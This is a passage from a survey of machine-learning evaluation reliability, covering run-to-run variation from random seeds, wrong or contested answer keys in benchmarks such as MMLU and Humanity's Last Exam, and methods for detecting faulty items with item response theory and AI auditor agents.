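*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training a 3-billion-parameter model on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the gain in average benchmark score stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points, while the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A single run would have been enough to establish the average gain, but not the effect on grammar.

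In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used six random seeds to train a speech recognition model, built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words the model got wrong differed by 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on audiobooks did worst. A version with an 8-billion-parameter language model, trained with three seeds, showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.06 and 2.66 points. Three seeds are too few to establish that the larger model is more stable.

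Ginjala and colleagues also checked whether the variation came from having too few test recordings. They built a larger accent test, with 8,998 recordings instead of 2,333. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings fell by a factor of nine, but their measure of inequality between accents still varied about as much from seed to seed. More training data did help. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, changing the seed affected most measures of fairness less than changing the audio compression did, whereas with 460 hours the seed had usually mattered more.

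### Variation in post-training

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for good results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming tasks with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the share of problems solved was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Such small variation makes scores easier to compare, but it isn't strong evidence against underspecification, which allows scores on measures close to the training goal to be stable. In one setting, the 32-billion-parameter models solved 61.7% of problems, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the share that exceeded the resource limits varied more, averaging 17.3%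 with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

Studies of other behavior find more variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times on the same data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another, though randomness in generating answers may account for part of the gap. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five kinds of post-training on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how closely their answers matched the views of a political party. The typical standard deviation across three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method, and was lowest with DPO.

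The main score can be unstable too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that repeating the same fine-tuning changed results on a 1,000-item benchmark about twice as much as sampling error would. A difference in scores between two training recipes could therefore be due to the seed.

Reward models, which developers use to train language models, provide direct evidence of underspecification in post-training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 model with five seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more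 than half the time on two of the three tasks.

Some of those disagreements may be harmless, because several of the 16 answers could be almost equally good. More worryingly, when one reward model selected an answer, others with different pretraining seeds rated it much lower than the selecting model did, and the gap remained in larger models. Training a language model to score highly on one reward model made the reward models disagree more, especially when training let the language model move far from its starting point. Two reward models that score equally on held-out preferences can therefore produce assistants that behave differently.

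Combining five reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than using one or combining five that shared a pretraining seed. It did not solve the problem, because the models had some faults in common. For example, the reward models for summaries could all favor answers that were too long. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also found that a reward model's values depend on the language model it is built from, but it compared different base models, not repeated runs of one. None of these studies covers a model close to the leading ones of late 2026, so it is unknown how much a second training run would change the behavior of those leading models.

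## Wrong answer keys and questions with no single right answer

When we compare two models on any test, we assume that each item has one correct answer and that the answer key lists it. An item can violate this assumption in three ways.

The simplest problem is a wrong answer key. One question in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, asks which of four options is a biotic factor (a living part of the environment) that could affect a population's growth rate. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, although another option is a sudden reduction in the animals available as food.

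An underspecified item does not give enough information to determine the answer it is graded against. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found an MMLU math question about a curve defined by a pair of equations that were missing from the question. They also found a problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that starts with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty.

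Other items are contested, meaning that competent people read them carefully and still disagree. Bowman and colleagues give an example from SNLI with the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three of the five annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The vote for contradiction may be a mistake, but the choice between the other two labels depends on how much a reader infers from a smile and a costume.

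To tell an underspecified item from a contested one, an auditor can ask whether a clearer question would settle the answer. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about how far people in Ethiopia considered political parties corrupt in 2013. One reputable source supports the answer key and another contradicts it. Naming the source in the question would fix this, so the item is underspecified. The umbrella item cannot be fixed this way. The task is to judge what follows from the premise as written, so adding a fact to the premise would only produce a different pair.

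An auditor can correct a wrong answer key and keep the question, but has to rewrite or delete an underspecified question. A contested question may need only a change in scoring.

### How many items are faulty

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten well-known datasets (six of images, three of text and one of audio). They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged item to five online workers, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were errors by this standard. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of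 doodles.

These rates are minimums because the workers never saw the unflagged items. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. But in more than half of these cases, the photograph fit both the given label and another one, so the 20% figure overstates how often ImageNet's labels are simply wrong.

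Gema and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 questions from each MMLU subject. They called the result MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. The rate varied widely between subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty and about 30% had a wrong key. For example, the keyed answer to one virology question about preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

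Many of the faults came from copying. In college chemistry, software split some long questions in the wrong place, so part of the question became option A and the original option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" of a text the reader doesn't have. The law questions assume United States law without mentioning it, which an American reviewer could easily miss.

The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a question contained an error. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. The error rate for a subject like virology therefore depends partly on the reviewers' judgment.

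Vendrow and colleagues tried to produce "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough that a reliable model should score 100%. They tested several leading models of early 2025 on items from 15 older benchmarks where models already did well, and read every item that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions.

| Benchmarks | Items checked | Badly written | Wrong key |
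|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of simple arithmetic problems | 442 | 21 | 3 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| MMLU high school math | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| Three logic tests | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Three reading comprehension tests | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| VQA v2 (questions about pictures) | 600 | 352 | not counted |

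Outside VQA, badly written questions outnumbered wrong keys 310 to 26, so correcting keys alone would fix very little. The totals also depend on strict standards. Many reading comprehension questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer, which is a serious fault when a script grades the answers but a minor one when a person does. Others made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker wrote by changing "is" to "isn't" in an ordinary question to test whether models would decline to answer.

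These counts are minimums too, because the team never read the items on which every model agreed with the key. Models can all answer an ambiguous question in the sense its writer intended, or all give the same wrong answer as the key.

The latest count for MMLU has the opposite blind spot. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes work that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted on December 1, 2026. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave another. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models' answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

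One of the questions is what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys. The other 29 were new, even though researchers had been correcting the benchmark for more than two years. The full number of wrong keys is much higher than 63, because MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and the models' answers unanimously contradicted only 34 of those. Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 gives at least 114 wrong keys, or about 2% of the questions. The 6.49% estimate is higher partly because it also includes unclear questions and questions with several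 right answers.

Repairing a benchmark can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten options per question instead of four. A language model wrote the extra wrong options. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses statistics to find suspicious items, traced one wrong key to this step. The correct value, 209.1 meters, was still among the options, but the key now listed 198.7 as the answer.

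### Why hard benchmarks have more faults

People who build difficult benchmarks often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. Like AFLite's filtering, this selects for wrong keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong key. Keeping only the missed questions leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

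Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, had a selection rule of this kind. It accepted only questions that leading models had failed (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of experts and its own agents. It reported that published research directly conflicted with the answers to 29% of them (± 3.7 percentage points). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of this element, and they expect it to be a solid.

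Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. Their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, and they reported a rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark. They argued that such rates are normal for expert material, since physicians often disagree about complex cases. They also calculated that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, as in a review similar to FutureHouse's.

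Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from how many experts must object, and some may come from the different sets of questions. The larger dispute is whether a contested answer is a fault. HLE's instructions called for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and a question on which qualified experts disagree doesn't meet that standard. Even the makers' figure is large for a benchmark on which the best models are competing for the last few points.

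Later reviews also found many faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of HLE's physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to review the entire benchmark. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The number of questions that originally had correct answers may be higher than 668, because some revisions changed wording or notation, and questions from fields without clear standards of proof mostly went into the uncertain group.

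The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 points higher on the repaired benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Part of this gain may be an artifact of the review, because the team used models' answers as evidence when looking for errors, and errors that hurt the models were easier to notice. But experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias.

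The same concentration of faults appears in other fields. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit medical exam questions without showing it how other models had answered. On 94 questions, all 12 tested models missed the official answer and at least eight chose the same "wrong" one. The audit found fault with 59 of these questions. Because the auditor is a language model and may share the other models' mistakes, the team released the findings for clinicians to check.

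### How faulty items change rankings

Suppose a test has 200 items, ten of which have wrong keys. Model A answers every question correctly. Model B makes four mistakes on the items with correct keys, and its answers match the wrong key on six of the other ten.

| Model | Right on 190 sound items | Matches on 10 wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 0 | 190/200 = 95% |
| B | 186 | 6 | 192/200 = 96% |

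The better model comes second. With ρ as the share of items with wrong keys, a as a model's accuracy on sound items and m as the share of wrong keys it matches, the score is

score = (1 − ρ)a + ρm.

B scores higher than A when its advantage in the second term exceeds its disadvantage in the first. Here B gains 0.05 × 0.6, or three points, from the wrong keys and loses two on the sound items. If both models matched the same share of wrong keys, the errors would shift both scores equally and could not change their order.

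A model might match wrong keys because it has memorized the benchmark, or because it shares the key writer's misconception. Gema and colleagues found that models sometimes scored at least as well on MMLU's faulty law and logic questions as on the sound ones, and suggested that the models had learned the questions in training. The law results may have a simpler explanation. A question that depends on US law without saying so is faulty, but a model that assumes US law can still match the key.

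Wrong keys matter most when scores are high. A model that gets half of the sound items right misses 95 of them, and the ten wrong keys can add at most ten more apparent mistakes. For model A, all ten apparent mistakes come from the key. A model can score above 95% on this test only by giving some wrong answers. Leading models also often score within a point or two of each other, so a few faulty items can decide which ranks first.

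How often this happens in practice is less clear. Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank after removing faulty questions. In virology, one version of Llama 3.1 went from 16th place to first, but the first ranking included dozens of models and the second only ten. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound. Four models tied for first with 40 correct answers (93%), and the models in fifth place got 39. Some of the other changes must have a different cause. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, and deletion alone could cause that drop only if more than four-fifths of the questions had been faulty.

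In other cases, correcting the benchmark barely changed the rankings. Removing 125 flagged questions from the medical test in *From Small to Large* raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the order only by separating two tied models. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged.

On the mislabeled photographs alone, however, the order nearly reversed. NASNet fell from first of the 34 models on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Some reversal is expected, because a model that matches the wrong label on a photograph can't also match the right one. But the larger models evidently reproduced the annotators' mistakes more often. The team estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share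 of mislabeled photographs rose from about 3% to 9%. Label errors can therefore change a ranking when some models learn to repeat them, but they mostly shift the scores when they affect all models about equally.

Faulty items also hide real failures. Once a benchmark's top score reaches about 95%, researchers tend to attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and move on to a harder test. When Vendrow and colleagues tested leading models on their cleaned benchmarks, the models still made simple mistakes. In one item, stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most models took "it" to be the pen instead of the coffee. These models date from early 2025, so the example may not reflect what current models get wrong.

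### Is disagreement noise or information?

The standard way to label contested items is by majority vote, as in SNLI. This makes sense if each item has a true label that annotators sometimes miss. If each of five annotators is independently right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time.

Voting works less well when careful readers disagree. Suppose that 60% of them would label a pair neutral and 40% would label it entailment. A random group of five will produce a majority for entailment 32% of the time, so the gold label depends on which five people labeled the pair. If the gold label is neutral, a model that answers entailment is marked wrong even though 40% of careful readers would give the same answer.

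Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether more careful annotation would remove disagreement in NLI. They collected about 50 ratings for each of roughly 500 sentence pairs, using a sliding scale instead of three labels. If the differences were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value, but for about a fifth of the pairs, two or more clusters fit better. The disagreement persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context people received. They concluded that a single label discards information about what the sentences mean to people, and that models should have to predict the whole distribution of judgments.

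Nie, Zhou and Bansal released ChaosNLI in 2020. The dataset contains 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from existing benchmarks. Models were almost perfect on items where annotators mostly agreed, but barely better than guessing where agreement was low. Much of the remaining room for improvement on these benchmarks was therefore in items whose gold label was close to arbitrary.

With so many labels, a researcher can compare a model's probabilities with the human shares. One standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

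KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [ p(y) / q(y) ],

where p(y) is the share of people who chose label y and q(y) is the model's probability for it. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose people split 60% to 40% between neutral and entailment. A model that gives neutral 99% and entailment 1% has a divergence of 1.7 bits, while one that gives 55% and 45% has a divergence of 0.007. Accuracy would treat them as equally good, since both prefer the majority label.

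Defenders of single labels can reply that a distribution of 100 answers includes careless ones, and that a model shouldn't get credit for predicting those. The VariErr NLI study partly supports them, since its annotators later judged about 15% of their own labels to be errors. But they stood by the other 85%, and the items had been selected for disagreement, so voting would also have discarded many labels that people had good reasons for. Asking annotators to explain and then recheck their labels separates errors from legitimate disagreement better than any vote, though it costs much more.

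The best scoring rule also depends on what the item asks. Whether a smiling woman counts as happy is a question about how people use words, so the distribution of their answers is part of what a model should predict. A majority vote can't establish whether a drug is safe. If experts disagree about that, a benchmark's maker can ask what a named guideline recommends, accept more than one answer or drop the question. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revision of a long-document benchmark, changed 106 of 1,082 items. In 38 of them, it reworded the question but kept the answer, in some cases because the document supported two readings.

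The visual question answering dataset VQA v2 has ten human answers per question. Its usual metric gives partial credit for an answer that one or two people gave and full or nearly full credit for an answer that three or more gave. Each question still has an official answer, which *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) calls disputed if at most four of the ten annotators gave it. For example, two annotators gave the official answer "dissecting worm". In a sample of 50,000 questions, the official answer was disputed for 20% of questions about numbers and 34% of other open questions. Among the open questions that every tested model failed, it was disputed for 79%.

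For yes-or-no questions the rate was only 0.2%, but with two possible answers, one will nearly always get at least five votes out of ten. Even an evenly split question would not count as disputed, so the low rate doesn't show that people agreed.

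## Finding bad items from models' answers and with AI reviewers

An auditor can use a data map to decide which items to read first. Models' existing answers can help too, because a faulty item tends to produce an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers. An auditor can also have an AI model read the items, along with the files and scripts that grade them.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. It takes a table of right and wrong answers and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together. In its four-parameter form, the probability that model m matches the gold label of item i is

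P(match) = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) · σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

- θₘ is the model's ability. The scale is arbitrary, so researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.
- bᵢ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the probability is halfway between c and d.
- aᵢ is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the probability changes around that point.
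- cᵢ is the guessing floor, the probability for a very weak model. It is normally about 0.25 for an item with four choices.
- dᵢ is the ceiling, the probability for a very strong model. It is normally close to 1.

A computer searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable. The table shows three invented four-choice items, all with a = 2 and c = 0.25.

| Model's ability | Sound item (b = 0, d = 1) | Sound but very hard item (b = 2, d = 1) | Mislabeled item (b = 0, d = 0) |
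|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33.9% | 25.2% | 22.0% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 91.1% | 33.9% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 62.5% | 0.4% |

For a model with an ability of 1, σ(2 × 1) is 0.881. On the sound item, this gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.881 = 0.911. On the mislabeled item, it gives 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.881 = 0.030. Weak models guess, so they match the wrong key about a quarter of the time, while strong models almost never match it because they choose the right answer.

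Most models get both very hard items and mislabeled items wrong, so low accuracy on an item doesn't show whether it is hard or mislabeled. Comparing weaker and stronger models helps distinguish them, because stronger models do better on hard items but worse on mislabeled ones.

### Testing for a ceiling of zero

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four benchmarks test preference judgments, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request, and three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science.

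They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which stronger models generally did better. They then held those estimates fixed and fitted a curve to each item separately. Otherwise, mislabeled items could distort the ability estimates that the method uses to find them.

The obvious next step would be to rank the items by their estimated ceilings, but almost two-thirds of the ceilings were practically 1, and 151 were practically 0. Ceilings that are nearly equal can't show which of those items to check first. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution, and it gave one mislabeled item a ceiling of 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and computed

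Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ(d = 0) − ℓᵢ(d = 1),

where ℓᵢ is the average log-probability of the models' actual answers under the best curve with that ceiling. A positive value means that a falling curve explains the answers better than a rising one.

Suppose the weakest of the four models in the table matches the key and the other three don't. The mislabeled curve gives this pattern a probability of 0.186, and the very hard curve gives it 0.046. The difference in log-probability is 1.40, or 0.35 per model. Four models are too few to conclude much, but the same average difference across 114 models would be strong evidence that the item is mislabeled.

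Land and Bikel could fit 19,164 items, of which 874 had a positive score. To check these, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to classify items as correctly labeled, mislabeled or subjective, based on other models' arguments for the benchmark's answer and for the main alternative. With subjective items left out, GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the top 200 as mislabeled. It classified 81% of all 874 as mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items.

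Much of this success comes from focusing on strong models. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models missed them gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200, compared with 73.5% when counting misses by all the models. IRT improves on simple counting, but an auditor without IRT software could still find many of the same errors.

The method also needs many models. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

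Land and Bikel traced the errors they found to three sources. The most common was a mechanical rule for deciding which response is better. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether models prefer style to substance by pairing a short good response with a long flawed one, but some of the short responses had become useless. For a request to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the "better" response only restated the request in one sentence, while the "worse" response contained a working program.

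Other errors came from older benchmarks. One GSM8K problem asks how many apples two neighbors eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key gives 150. The multiple-choice version of the test copied the key and did not list 240 as an option.

The remaining items had no single best answer. Land and Bikel reviewed 16 high-scoring mathematics items from the MATH benchmark, and all 16 had two options that expressed the same answer, such as "20" and "20%". Strong models could solve the problem and still pick the option marked wrong in the answer key.

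Mislabeled items can also help identify models that fit a benchmark too closely. Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model with a high score on one of the preference benchmarks, agreed with 78% of the suspicious gold labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have learned the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but its answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

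### Items that don't correlate with the rest

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for a related pattern without fitting a curve to each item. They start from the common practice of reporting one average score per model. If that score contains everything a model's answers reveal about its ability, then the benchmark measures a single ability, and the items follow the simplest IRT model:

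P(match) = σ(θ − b).

This is the earlier formula with a discrimination of 1, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Let Xⱼ and Xₖ be a model's results on two items, each 1 or 0. Once the ability θ is known, the results are independent, so

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ(θ), pₖ(θ)) ≥ 0.

The covariance can't be negative because both probabilities rise with ability. If an item correlates negatively with most others, either the item is faulty or the assumption of one ability is wrong.

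One faulty item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype. It asks in heavy slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. A model that doesn't know the slang writes a harmless story about a bird and gets a better score.

For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues picked the 50 items with the most suspicious correlations and gave them to reviewers who knew the subject. For example, two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical items, and a native speaker reviewed a Thai exam. In one Thai item, the correct option should have been "7 nouns", but software processing a scanned page had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three.

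The reviewers confirmed faults in 84% of the flagged items (42 of 50) on one benchmark, but that was the highest rate among the nine benchmarks and isn't typical. The reviewers also knew the items were suspect, which may have made them more likely to find faults.

Truong and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1's rank on GSM8K to show that bad items matter. The model ranked third from the bottom before other researchers revised the benchmark and second from the top afterward. Those researchers marked 88 of the 997 items as invalid, which is enough to reorder models with close scores. The expert who reviewed the flagged items found 16 more invalid items.

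The method's main weakness is its assumption that a benchmark measures only one ability. If a mathematics benchmark contained a few geometry items, and the models best at geometry were worse at everything else, those items would correlate negatively with the rest even if their answer keys were right. Deleting them would make the benchmark more consistent by removing an ability it was meant to test, as deleting VQA-2's hard region would.

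The models also need to differ from one another. Human exams can have thousands of test-takers from varied backgrounds, whereas an auditor may have fewer than 100 models, many with similar training. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

### AI agents that read the tasks

Statistics can show that an item has unusual results, but someone still has to find out why. Truong and colleagues had o1, an OpenAI model, review the first 100 GSM8K items, giving it the answer key and several models' answers as well. About 30 of the items were invalid, and all but two of those had grading faults. For instance, the grader accepted "$7" for one item but rejected "$7.00". A reviewer who read only the questions and the key would have missed this.

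Agent tasks have many more parts that can go wrong. Auto Benchmark Audit, the system that Wang and colleagues built, uses AI agents to inspect them:

1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark's code, data and paper, and works out where each task keeps its instruction, reference answer, tests and other files.
2. The collector writes and runs a script that lists these locations in a standard format. The same auditor can then handle a medical quiz and a programming task.
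3. An auditor agent opens the files for one task and checks them against a written rubric.
4. For each issue, the auditor records the category, the severity, the files that contain the evidence and a suggested repair.

The rubric has three categories:

- **Instruction:** the wording leaves out something that the grading requires. The agent might have to "sort the records", while the test accepts only one order that the instruction never mentions.
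- **Environment:** the computer provided for the task doesn't allow what the instruction asks. The agent might have to search a project's version history when the necessary program isn't installed.
- **Evaluation:** the reference answer is wrong, or the grading rejects good solutions or accepts bad ones. A test might fail a correct program because its output lacks a final line break.

To judge severity, the auditor imagines five competent developers who see only the instruction. If most of them could produce a solution that passes, there is no issue. An issue is minor if a developer could overcome it with deliberate work, such as consulting documentation, and major if expertise can't overcome it because essential information is missing or the tests check something else. A task doesn't count as faulty just because it is difficult.

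Wang and colleagues ran the auditor with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at about $0.60 per task. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one major issue and the share with only minor issues.

| Subject of the benchmarks | Tasks | Major issue (%) | Only minor issues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2 | 15.7 |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5 | 13.3 |
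| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4 | 24.4 |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7 | 16.8 |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7 | 13.3 |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| Search and retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1 | 21.1 |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| All | 34,285 | 25.7 | 15.1 |

Mathematics has the lowest share, probably because its tasks usually have a definite answer that a program can check. About half of the issues in safety concerned evaluation. Safety benchmarks often use another language model as the grader, and Wang and colleagues point to unreliable graders and incomplete tests.

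The safety figure also depends heavily on three benchmarks, PrefCleanBench, BenchmarkCards and SeCodePLT, in which the auditor flagged 488 of 516 tasks. Without them, the figure would be 34%. When the auditor flags nearly every task in a benchmark for a major issue, the likely cause is something the tasks share, such as a grading script, or the auditor's misunderstanding of how the benchmark works.

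### Why a flagged share is not an error rate

Wang and colleagues tested the auditor's reliability by comparing its findings with issues that people had already identified or confirmed in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. BIXBench and ScienceAgentBench test scientific data analysis. Recall is the share of known issues that the auditor found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a known issue. A strict match must identify the same cause as the known issue.

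| Benchmark | Known issues | Auditor's findings | Strict recall (%) | Strict precision (%) | Precision with partial matches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 24 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| BIXBench | 24 | 28 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 71.4 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 27 | 83.3 | 40.7 | 51.9 |

41% to 58% of the findings matched a known issue. The true precision is probably higher, because the lists of known issues are incomplete and a newly discovered fault counts as a false alarm. On Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor also reported 11 findings in seven tasks that weren't on the list, and the researchers confirmed eight of them by hand.

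A manual review of 56 major issues from 12 widely used benchmarks is a better guide. The researchers fully agreed with 73% of the issues and at least partly with 91%. Because the sample was small, the 73% could be about ten points too high or too low by chance.

Multiplying 25.7% by 73% gives an unreliable estimate, 19%, of the share of tasks with a major fault. The 12 benchmarks may not represent the other 156, and precision could be much lower in safety and medicine, where the auditor flagged the most. The calculation also leaves out faults that the auditor missed, of which there were probably many, given the recall figures. The 73% also applies to issues rather than tasks, and a task with three flagged issues is faulty if any one of them is real.

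The result also depends on what the auditor can read, because some faults show up only when an agent runs the task. Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on eight benchmarks, this time with records of agents attempting the tasks. On average, the original audit had flagged only 53% of the major issues that the new one found.

The auditor flagged major issues in 137 of 500 questions (27%) from Humanity's Last Exam, while the exam's makers put the share with disputed answers at 15.4%. The two figures measure different things, because the auditor also counts unclear wording and unfair grading as major issues. People can best use the flagged share to decide which benchmarks and tasks to check first.

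### BenchGuard

BenchGuard, the auditor that Tu and colleagues developed, uses a simpler method. It puts the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the description of the environment into one prompt instead of letting an agent explore the files. The model has to work out what the task requires, check each part, and then combine findings that a single repair would resolve.

Nine subject experts had helped check the tasks in ScienceAgentBench, but Tu and colleagues still found 12 faults, which the benchmark's makers later confirmed. One instruction was to analyze a heart recording with 1,000 measurements per second, but the reference solution used a different file with 100 per second. These 12 faults are the "known issues" for ScienceAgentBench in the table above. Because an AI auditor found them, they are probably the kind that AI auditors find easily, so the 83.3% recall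 is likely too high.

BIXBench is a fairer test because experts revised 17 of its 50 verified tasks without using BenchGuard. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of them (54.2%). Auto Benchmark Audit, using the same model, found 15 (62.5%). Letting an agent explore the files may help, but a difference of two issues is too small to be sure.

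Pooling the findings of five models raised BenchGuard's recall to 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%) and cost less than $15 in total. It also produced 383 findings for people to sort through, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 findings that matched no expert revision and judged 24 of them, covering five separate cases, to be strong evidence of a further problem.

However, the experts had missed some real problems. In one task, the reference solution removed two samples from the data, but the instruction didn't mention this. All five models noticed the omission. A person who wrote the solution, or who knew why removing the samples made sense, could easily overlook it.

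### Wrong labels in preference data

Preference datasets are harder to audit because the gold label is someone's opinion. Researchers use the 8,552 response pairs in the test split of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to check whether a model has learned human preferences.

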